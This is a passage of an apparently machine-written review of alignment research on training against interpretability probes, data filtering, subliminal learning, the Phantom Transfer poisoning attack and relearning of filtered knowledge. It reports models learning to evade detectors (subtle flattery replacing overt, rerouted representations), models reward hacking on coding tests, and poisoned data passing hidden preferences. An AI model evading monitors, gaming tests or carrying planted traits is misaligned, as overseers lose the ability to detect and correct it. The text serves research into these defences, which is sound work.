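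The grading probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model cannot improve its grade by representing a correction differently. The reward also includes ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic, so the model cannot earn a high reward with nonsense that the probes grade well.

Of the full system's 58% reduction in false claims, 10 points came from the trained model's own improvement and 13 from successful corrections and retractions. The other 35 points came from leaving the corrections in the text while the model wrote the rest of its answer, which made later claims more accurate. With the same monitoring and its corrections left in the text, the original model reduced false claims by roughly 31% without any training, so training accounts for only part of the benefit.

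The side effects were small. After training, the model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not reduced its errors by making fewer claims. Its scores on ten standard tests mostly stayed within a point of the original model's, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Using the probes during the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the facts with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

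The probes also still worked on the trained model. When the grading probes chose the best of 32 candidate corrections, they did about equally well with activations from the trained model and from the original. On the trained model, 85% to 88% of the claims flagged by the monitoring probes were false, though the probes caught only 56% to 61% of all false claims. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct mistakes was easier for the model than evading the probes, but they accept that further training could change this.

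This was a less demanding test than BLOCK-EM's, in which every example pushed against the penalty. Here, no other part of the reward favored false claims, so training put little pressure on the model to keep making them. The same Gemini-based process labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so errors it tended to miss could have escaped both the probes and the evaluation, although the researchers also checked labels by hand.

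### What happens when the reward favors the trait

Suppressing a trait with a frozen detector is harder when raters like the trait and the detector recognizes only part of it. Suppose a model starts with 25% overt flattery, 5% subtle flattery and 70% plain answers. Raters give either kind of flattery one extra point of reward. The detector scores overt flattery 1 and everything else 0, and the developer subtracts twice this score from the reward. The exponential formula for the best possible model gives these shares, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

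| β | Penalty | Overt flattery | Subtle flattery | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 45% | 9% | 46% |
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| 0.2 | None | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0% | 91% | 9% |

At β = 1, the penalty more than halves total flattery. At β = 0.2, the reward can change the model more, and the penalty mostly replaces overt flattery with subtle flattery. The detector's average score falls almost to zero, although the model flatters in 91% of its answers.

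A filter that used the same detector would miss the same subtle flattery. If the developer deleted the overt flattery from the unpenalized model's answers and fine-tuned on the rest, the new model would flatter subtly in 16% of answers at β = 1 and 91% at β = 0.2. The frozen detector prevents the internal rerouting seen in BLOCK-EM, but neither reward training nor filtering can act on flattery the detector misses.

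### The case against training on detectors

Critics expect any detector used in training to become less reliable. Steven Byrnes quotes two of them in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique", because developers need the same tools to detect misbehavior. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning Systems Will Probably Look Like "Training on Interp"* (2026) adds that lowering a probe's score usually takes a much smaller change to the network than removing a complicated behavior.

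Byrnes agrees with the critics about the straightforward use of detectors to train language models, but considers the objection weaker if the training signal cannot directly alter the representations that the detector uses. Byrnes's example is human compassion. A person's beliefs about a friend's suffering affect what the person wants, but wanting good news does not change those beliefs. A frozen copy provides a similar separation because no gradient reaches the activations that the detector scores.

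Even then, as Byrnes acknowledges in a later correction, reward can strengthen a bad behavior that happens to escape the detector. In the example above, subtle flattery already appears in 5% of answers and earns more reward than the alternatives, so training can strengthen it without having to create it.

Training can teach models to evade detectors, and the experiments suggest that the risk depends heavily on how training uses the detector. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) took models that would comply with harmful requests and trained them with probes for harmful content as the only signal against compliance. The models wrote their own responses, and the gradient passed through the probes' scores, as it does in a live penalty. They call a probe "frozen" if its weights stay fixed, but even a frozen probe read the activations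 of the model being trained, not those of a fixed copy.

Training against fixed probes changed the probes' scores but left most of the harmful behavior in place. When Libon and colleagues updated the probes after each training step, harmful answers became much less common, and the models kept most of their general ability. A newly trained probe could also detect harmful content in the final model about as well as in the original. The new behavior was sometimes odd. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model treated "bomb" as a word for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

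*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends such research, but predicts that regularly retraining a probe will make training more effective but eventually produce a model that no probe can read. That did not happen in these runs, although longer training might still cause it.

Fel and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, later compared the approaches in the same setting. At the same level of general ability, a reward from a detector on a frozen copy left less harmful behavior than continuously updated probes, and it preserved detection better. In separate experiments on reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without properly doing the task, letting the gradient pass through the probe's score reduced hacking but made the original probe much less reliable. Without that gradient, the probe stayed largely reliable. Retraining a linear probe restored detection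 in most of their settings.

This partly answers critics of Goodfire's program, but retraining a probe requires labeled examples of the behavior, which may be hard to find if the behavior has become rare or changed form. The critics therefore want developers to reserve interpretability for testing, much as a teacher keeps exam questions out of lessons.

Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and for testing before release. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, so that they can run at every step, while testing can use slower and more thorough methods. Goodfire concedes that this separation is untested and that many tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a change that defeats one may defeat others. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* questions whether there is much to protect, since interpretability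 has not yet been shown to work well as a test. A reader commented on the post that AI companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has shown that it hides bad behavior, and that companies should first have to show that it doesn't.

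## What if no identifiable examples teach the behavior?

Deleting the examples that teach a trait removes the pressure that can make a penalized model reroute. But a developer can delete them only if a detector can tell them apart from the rest. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee looked for the training examples that caused a chatbot's broad habits and mostly failed to find any whose removal made a difference.

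### Detectors that worked on a known source

Rosser and Lee first tested their detectors on data with a known bad source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each detector ranked all 12,000 examples. The researchers then deleted the top half, trained a model on the rest, and collected 100 answers to each of eight questions.

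| How they chose the 6,000 deletions | Financial examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations during training | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

Three of the four detectors clearly beat random deletion. The probe did well even though it left 1,417 financial examples in the data. The fourth detector, EK-FAC, is the approximation to influence functions that Luo and colleagues also used. Its advantage over random deletion was small and could be chance. It deleted more financial examples than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment.

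### Broad habits in OLMo 3

The main experiment used OLMo 3 7B, an open model from Ai2. Before supervised fine-tuning, Ai2 pretrains the model on general text and then "mid-trains" it on 100 billion tokens, mostly of maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the supervised data that Ai2 used for its reasoning model. To save money, they trained only an adapter, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The adapter's rank, here 64, limits how complex a change it can make.

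They chose seven habits that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the mid-trained one:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

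For each habit, they wrote 100 test questions and had a judge model score the answers. Then they deleted the 10% or 25% of training examples that a detector ranked highest, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the result with the result of deleting the same number at random. For every habit except refusal, the targeted deletions generally did no better than random ones.

Deleting 10% of the training data did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", so the deletion should have been more than large enough to remove them all. For the habit of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted more and more data in the order of the judge model's ranking. The habit declined, but no faster than when they deleted data at random.

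Deleting the examples that a probe linked to using ethical frameworks reduced that habit, but probably only because the training run failed. The resulting model also resembled the mid-trained model on every other habit, so it seems to have learned little from fine-tuning.

Deleting the examples that the probe or the judge model ranked highest reduced refusal, as intended. Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusal, but adding the top-ranked quarter of the refusal examples to the coding data brought it back.

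The other habits all appeared after training on coding problems alone or on reasoning problems alone, although bold type and validation of feelings were weaker than after training on the full mix. A developer who deleted every conversation about emotions or politics could therefore still end up with a model that validates feelings and leans liberal.

Rosser and Lee also tried editing the data instead of deleting it. They removed the double asterisks that mark bold type from the training text, but the trained model used bold in as many answers as before. A reader had Claude attempt a quick replication and got a different result. Removing bold from the right part of the data reduced the model's use of it, but removing it from the coding data alone did not. The reader believed that the original test had changed only the coding data, although Rosser and Lee describe stripping the training data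 generally. In the replication, the mid-trained model used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original, perhaps because the questions differed. If the higher figure is right, fine-tuning had much less of this habit to teach. The bold result is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats the test with the original code and questions.

The scale of the experiment also matters, because a longer run on the full data might teach habits that this one did not, and a filter might then have more to remove. Only 49% of the fine-tuned model's answers counted as usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for Ai2's released model. One reader found the title mildly misleading, and the researchers agreed that their work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data.

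### Spread through the data, or already in the model?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these habits through weak signals in nearly every example, or the mid-trained model may already have them as part of an assistant persona, a set of traits that fine-tuning brings out all at once.

Ranking the examples doesn't help if they all contribute equally to the behavior. Suppose all 25,000 examples push the model toward a habit by the same amount. The top 10% then account for 10% of the push, the same as any other 10%.

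If a habit is part of a persona, fine-tuning can make it more common even when none of the examples encourage it. The mid-trained model gave usable assistant replies 14.5% of the time, and fine-tuning raised this to 49%. Suppose the model validates feelings in 60% of the answers it gives as an assistant and in none of its other answers. Validation would then rise from 9% to 29% of all answers, even though fine-tuning taught the model nothing about feelings. Any data that made the model act as an assistant more often, including coding problems, would have the same effect.

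Several tests favor the persona explanation for most of the habits. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable replies, its scores moved toward those of the fine-tuned model, and for some habits the gap closed completely. They also cut off the released model's answers just before a habit appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them, and it usually showed the habit too. This is not surprising, because some of its mid-training data came from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

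A gap did remain in these tests for refusal and validating feelings, so fine-tuning seems to have taught both. But only refusal responded clearly to filtering, and the persona explanation does not account for why filtering failed on validating feelings.

Rosser and Lee repeated parts of the experiment from the earlier, pretrained checkpoint to reduce the influence of mid-training. This model gave usable assistant replies only 0.6% of the time, but after four times as much fine-tuning it showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better here, especially for validating feelings when they deleted 10% of the data, and training on a narrow subject reproduced the habits less fully. Both results fit the idea that mid-training had already formed an assistant persona. But the models that scored lower on a habit often scored lower as assistants too, so some of the apparent benefit may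 have come from the models being less capable.

A reader who had worked on a related attack, Phantom Transfer, suggested that both explanations are partly right. On this view, features scattered through the text strengthen a persona, and the model also picks up that persona's other traits. No filter would find the responsible examples, because these features do not look like the trait.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

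In one well-studied case, the training text has no visible connection to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in four steps in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

1. They told a "teacher" model in its system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation, that it loves an animal such as the wolf.
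2. They had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model without the prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs.
4. They asked the student 50 questions about its favorite animal, 100 times each.

A Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers at the most effective adapter rank, up from 8.9% before training. The same method can transmit harmful traits. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on number sequences from a malicious teacher gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, up from zero.

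A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, if the teacher and student share the same base parameters, one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher in parameter space, whatever the text is about.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and that it weakened at ranks that were too low or too high. It also depended on the system prompt used in training. Without that prompt, the student's rate of mentioning wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models. Subliminal learning in this strict form is therefore a doubtful explanation for OLMo's habits, unless a closely related model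 wrote the training data. But Rosser and Lee did use an adapter, so their results might differ with full fine-tuning.

A suitable detector may flag data that looks clean to a person. Liu and colleagues scored each number sequence by how much more probable the model found it with the trait-inducing prompt than with neutral prompts. They sorted the sequences into six groups by score and trained a separate Qwen student on each. The highest-scoring group transmitted much more of the trait. The scores were weak predictors for single examples, since the correlation between an example's score and the effect of one training step on it was only 0.05 to 0.27. Over 200 steps, however, the correlation between a group's average score and the model's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Filtering by token can also work. Nief and colleagues cite earlier research that stopped the transfer by excluding from the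 loss any tokens on which teacher and student would make different predictions. But these detectors require the developer to know which trait to look for.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to ordinary text and to transfer between different models. They gave a teacher model the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and told it to answer briefly and to feel warmly about a target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 text patterns for the target, or in which a judge model found any favorable sentiment in any of three readings. The remaining data were short answers to everyday questions, such as a definition of an API.

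Students trained on this data still favored the target, even when the teacher came from another company. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target in 50 questions about its favorites, after training on data from Google's Gemma 3. The informed judge knew the target and how the attack worked.

| Target | Delete a random 10% | Filter with an informed judge | Paraphrase every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
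| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Models trained on clean answers almost never named the targets. With 50 questions, differences of ten points could easily be due to chance, but no defense in the table reliably stopped the attack. The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the examples in any dataset. Since the biased teacher had written every answer, at least 94% of the tainted data remained. The most effective filter, a classifier trained on labeled samples of the attack, stopped the transfer for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

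The examples may carry the signal faintly in their meaning rather than in a hidden code. One list of party supplies that the informed judge removed from the United Kingdom data included "bin liners", a British term. Open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more choice of words, transmitted more of the preference than narrow ones, and paraphrasing weakened the preference in most cases. Rosser and Lee suspect that an expert on Catholicism could see a slight bias in each example. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers could find such patterns.

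The attack's success also depended on the proportion of biased examples, not their number. In smaller datasets, 2,000 biased examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A developer who knows that a dataset came from an untrusted model can discard all of it, or dilute it heavily with other data, without finding the signal in any one answer.

### Reward hacking without any hacks in the data

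A filter can also check the wrong part of an example. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had one incorrect test. Passing every test required cheating by writing special code for the incorrect one. When the system prompt encouraged this, the model cheated in 28% of its answers.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and selected honest ones. They then used a judge model and manual checks to remove any remaining cheats, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training. When they kept the prompt in the training data, cheating decreased.

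The final code was honest, but the reasoning before it often was not. Half the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Some considered a workaround before rejecting it. With the prompt removed, the model learned to think about cheating without being asked, which is the reverse of inoculation prompting.

Training other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples helped separate the effect of the visible reasoning from any subliminal effect. Cheating increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, though, cheating ended higher than when the prompt stayed in the training data. Subliminal transfer should be weak between different models, so the visible reasoning probably caused much of the difference.

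This makes the case less discouraging for filtering than the number sequences are. A detector that read the reasoning could flag many of the examples, and a token filter could drop the reasoning from the loss and keep the code. Several readers asked for a run trained on the code alone, which Azarbal and colleagues agreed would be informative but had not done. The model trained on honest answers cheated nearly as much as one trained only on cheating. Another reader objected to this comparison because the second model's training data had included the prompt that asked for cheating, which probably made it less likely to cheat unprompted.

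### Would a feature penalty do better?

In principle, a live penalty can act on a change that no single example reveals, because it measures the model rather than the text. Suppose each of 10,000 training steps moves an activation toward a trait by 0.001, for a total of 10. Deleting a tenth of the data leaves a shift of 9. A penalty that pulls the activation back by 1% of its current shift at each step holds it near 0.1, where the pull and the push are equal. The developer needs to know which activation to watch, but not which examples are responsible. A frozen detector can't catch the change this way because it scores only the text, and text such as a list of numbers looks harmless.

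Some evidence suggests that subliminal learning leaves a direction to penalize. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar vector. When they reset the student's activations along this vector to the original model's level, more than half of the trait disappeared. However, they did this after training, so the student had no opportunity to learn the trait another way.

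Other results suggest that one direction may not be enough. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), replacing the activations of the components that write the trait into the teacher's output cut transfer by about half in the one setting tested. Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce Phantom Transfer by steering a teacher instead of prompting it. The steered teacher's data expressed the target sentiment openly but usually transmitted less of it than the prompted teacher's data.

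The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Liu and colleagues, who penalized a change in output probabilities, not in activations. They chose a fixed set of test questions and answers related to the trait. Let q be the list of log-probabilities that the model gives to those answers, and w a fixed set of weights that distinguishes a model with the trait from a neutral one. The model's drift toward the trait is

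$$d(\theta)=w\cdot(q_\theta-q_{\text{base}})$$

The penalty is zero while d stays within a narrow band around zero, and it grows with the square of the distance outside that band.

| Trait in a Qwen student | Before training | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Preference for owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Preference for dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
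| Preference for whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |

The student's accuracy on the number task fell by at most 0.14 percentage points in these runs, although in a Llama model the penalties on animal preferences lowered it by about four points. KL regularization lowered accuracy by about 12 points when it reduced malicious answers as much as the penalties did.

So a penalty can suppress a trait that isn't visible in the data, at least for the length of these runs. But the average measured drift for malice ended at zero while 6.4% of answers were still malicious, so the penalty did not cover everything that produced them. Liu and colleagues leave open whether longer training would bypass the penalty, as it did with BLOCK-EM.

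Their penalty also requires a named trait, but a developer whose data looks clean may not suspect one. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the need to name one by penalizing all drift from the original model, most strongly at the start of training. This limited transfer while keeping most of the task learning, and worked better than a constant penalty. Egan and colleagues instead try to find the unknown trait. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher, then look for the direction in the weight changes that is most consistent across datasets. The skills learned vary between datasets because the tasks differ, but the teacher's trait should appear in all of them. Removing this direction suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss on the tasks.

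For OLMo's habits, this search might find the assistant persona instead. Coding data and reasoning data both made the model act as an assistant, so that may be the most consistent change. Removing it would undo the purpose of fine-tuning.

No one appears to have published a test of a feature penalty on the habits that Rosser and Lee studied. The result would probably depend on the penalty's baseline. A penalty like BLOCK-EM's, which applies only to changes from the original model, stays at zero if the mid-trained model already activates a habit's features just as strongly when it reads an assistant's answer. Reward shaping had a similar limit with sycophancy. A penalty on the feature's absolute level could go further if the habit has its own direction, separate from the rest of the persona. Preventative steering did push sycophancy below its starting level, which is somewhat encouraging.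 Rosser and Lee had already trained a probe for each habit, which could supply the directions for a first test.

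## Is a capability that was never learned different from one that was suppressed?

The mid-trained OLMo model seldom answered as an assistant, yet it seems to have had most of the habits that Rosser and Lee tried to filter out, and almost any fine-tuning made them appear. So a behavior that never appears in a model's answers may be missing from the model or present but unused. Ordinary tests can't always distinguish the two, but further training often can.

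### Relearning cost

Researchers usually fine-tune the model on the removed material and count the tokens or steps it needs to reach the level of an ordinary model. This number matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Unlearned models often fail to match a model retrained without the data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover the removed content even when the new training data is harmless and doesn't contain it.

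A suppressed capability can return much faster than one that was never learned. *UnAct* (2026) tests two methods of making an image classifier forget one class of images and compares them with retraining the classifier without that class. After five steps of fine-tuning on data that included the missing class, the two unlearned models again recognized 87.3% and 33.6% of its images, while the retrained model recognized none.

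A model with two parameters suggests why. Let a skill's strength be the product ab, where a is how strongly an early layer detects the relevant pattern and b is how strongly a later layer uses it. Training on the skill minimizes ½(1 − ab)². A model that learned the skill and then had it suppressed might have a = 1 and b = 0, while one that never learned it might have a = b = 0.01. Both have almost no skill. With a step size of 0.01, the suppressed model reaches 90% of full strength in about 150 steps, and the model that never learned the skill takes about 570. The suppressed model relearns faster because its detector is still intact and the gradient for b is proportional to a.

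### Filtering knowledge out of pretraining

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject that the models should still know. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. To find medical tokens, they labeled a sample of text with SAE features and trained a small classifier on those labels, since running the SAE on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute.

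The experiments used two kinds of token filtering. Masking drops a medical token from the loss but leaves it in the text, so the model still reads it when predicting later tokens. Removal drops the token from the loss and also replaces it with a placeholder in the text. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed the model's ability in biology less than deleting whole documents did. Token filtering seems to suit medical vocabulary better than the diffuse traits in the preference-training experiments.

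In the largest model, removal slowed medical learning more than 7,000-fold, meaning an ordinary model could have predicted medical text equally well with less than one seven-thousandth of the training compute. Document filtering slowed it about 30-fold, and both slowdowns grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

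These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A poor classifier can still work if the developer sets a low threshold and accepts losing a lot of harmless text, because a large enough model can learn the wanted material from what remains. But the more aggressive filters made the models somewhat worse at everything.

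The effect on relearning was far smaller than the slowdown. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model. For comparison, they used Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model to replace its activations on the unwanted subject with a random vector. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, masking took 3 times as many, and removal took 13 times as many (the paper's introduction gives this as tenfold). Yet all of this relearning took less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens, as Marosi and Antal (2026) point out in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, and the share fell as models grew.

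In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on biological threats, a subject closer to the real concern. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter deleted any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Neither filter noticeably reduced general ability, and the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on fill-in-the-blank questions about the removed subject.

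The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, scrambles a finished model's activations when the unwanted subject comes up. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

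Filtered models could still use information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. So they lacked the facts but could still understand and apply them. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts this way, but no defense withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

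The fine-tuning result also might not hold against a longer attack, because the 300 million tokens were only 0.055% of what the model saw in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker little. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, since the benchmark and dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

### What the rest of the data teaches

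Marosi and Antal made a more controlled comparison by matching models never taught a skill with models that had learned and then lost it. Their main test used chess models of up to 163 million parameters, trained on game records. The skill was replying legally when the king is in check, which happens in about 7% of positions. For the untaught models, they left those replies in the text but excluded them from the loss, as in masking. The other models first learned to answer checks through normal training. Marosi and Antal then either stopped training them on those replies or applied an active unlearning method, such as gradient ascent, which makes the correct moves less probable.

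When the missing training signal returned, the untaught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that started from the same level but had once had the skill. When training resumed without any replies to check, models unlearned by gradient ascent reached 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 steps, on a scale where 1 means fully legal replies, while the untaught models moved by less than 0.03.

The gap varied with the skill. For a rule about closing rings in written chemical formulas, untaught models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens as models that had undergone unlearning. For subject–verb agreement in web text, they needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, but unlearning had not reduced that skill to the level of untaught models.

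Starting from the best checkpoint of each run, even the chess models that were never taught to answer checks learned to do so with less than 1% of the tokens that training from scratch would take. Including the steps that restart the optimizer, they needed up to 7.5%. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn a made-up rule of equal difficulty as to learn the real one, so they had already learned something specific to answering checks.

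Much of the models' skill at choosing among legal replies to check came from other positions. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move played above every other legal reply 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. They were worse than fully trained models at avoiding illegal moves.

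A simple formula describes how the two sources combine. If training keeps a fraction f of the relevant examples, the odds of a legal reply are

$$\text{odds}(f) = f\,\text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\,\text{odds}(0)$$

where all three models are equally good at predicting everything else. Suppose full training gives odds of 19 to 1 and no training on checks gives even odds. Keeping a tenth of the examples then gives 2.8 to 1, or 74% legal replies. A version of the formula with one average value for what the other data contributes closely predicted the results of 15 small chess models without any fitting. Most other skills needed fitted values.

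The same experiments support the equivalence of filtering and reweighting, at least in a single pass through the data. Weighting every reply to check at 0.1 produced the same level of skill as keeping a random tenth of them at full weight.

Marosi and Antal's results also explain why filtering can look both stronger and weaker as models grow. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens because the removed examples account for a growing share of the skill. But better general ability also makes the missing part easier to learn.

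A 7-billion-parameter model trained with only 3% of the usual documents about the Rust programming language recovered most of its ability to write Rust with little further training. At first, 18% of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After further training on the unfiltered corpus, equal to 13% of its original training, 37% compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

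### Adding suppression to filtering

Suppression after training adds little to a filter when the suppressed skills come back quickly, but Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that suppression during pretraining can add a lot. They removed the most medical 20% of the corpus and trained on the rest. Every 50 steps, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents, which effectively gave those documents a negative weight.

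The table shows their results for models with about one billion parameters. The relearning cost is the number of PubMed tokens a model had to be fine-tuned on to predict held-out PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much worse each model did than the unfiltered model on biology questions before this fine-tuning.

| Method | Relearning cost | Relative to document filtering | Added loss on biology questions |
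|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 | 0.59 |

Suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in a model with 113 million parameters to twentyfold here. But fine-tuning eventually undid every method, and these amounts of data are small. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, and two million is only 0.01% of the suppressed model's pretraining data.

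PubMed loss may also overstate how much medicine the models relearned, since part of the improvement probably came from learning the style of research papers. Even after the suppressed model caught up on PubMed text, it did worse on medical questions than the model trained with document filtering alone.

Glarou and Jaggi also had to keep separate running averages of past gradients for pretraining and for suppression. With a single shared set, the models had a much higher loss on medicine before fine-tuning, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. A high initial loss is thus a poor guide to how long suppression will last. Sharing the averages also damaged performance on biology much more.

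Long suppression can make a skill harder to relearn than to learn for the first time. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, relearning deleted grammar rules took longer the more the network had trained without them. One level of rules took only a few steps to learn from scratch but more to relearn, because training had to undo the suppression first.

These results fit with the chess experiments if the outcome depends on the internal machinery that suppression leaves behind. Unlearning a finished skill may leave most of that machinery in place. Suppression throughout pretraining may keep it from forming, especially when a filter has removed the text that would build it. Without the filter, Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model lost more general ability for the same resistance. The BLOCK-EM penalty was used with training data that kept reinforcing the trait, and misalignment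 returned.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a compromise between deleting data and training on it normally. The model learns the unwanted subject, but the method is designed to keep that knowledge in a small set of parameters that the developer can later delete.

The researchers reserve a few parameters in each layer. Text labeled as being about the unwanted subject updates only these parameters. For some of the text labeled as safe, the researchers switch the reserved parameters off so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text, including anything the labels missed, trains the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

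The method tolerates missed examples better than a filter does. Once the reserved parameters hold most of what the model has learned about a subject, unlabeled text about that subject mainly updates those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The finished model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from about 965,000 tokens, whereas a filter with the same labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

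Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter deleted articles labeled as biology, and a strict filter also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Fine-tuning restored biology after 50 steps in a model unlearned with RMU, 325 steps with the weak filter, and 350 steps with either the strict filter or selective gradient masking. The masked model kept more of the neighboring subjects than the strictly filtered one, but masking made general learning take about 5% to 6% more compute. The model's slight general weakness may explain part of its resistance to relearning biology. When compared with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, it relearned biology at a similar rate in the later stages.

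The amount of training needed to relearn a capability is hard to compare between studies. Undoing the filters took 85 to 92 million tokens in this experiment and only 0.1 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, but the two experiments differed in subject, fine-tuning method and target level.

### Why complete filtering guarantees no minimum cost

If harmful data was collected independently and played no part in training, complete filtering guarantees that the model's parameters contain no information about that particular dataset. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this guarantee sets no minimum on how long the model would take to learn the same material later.

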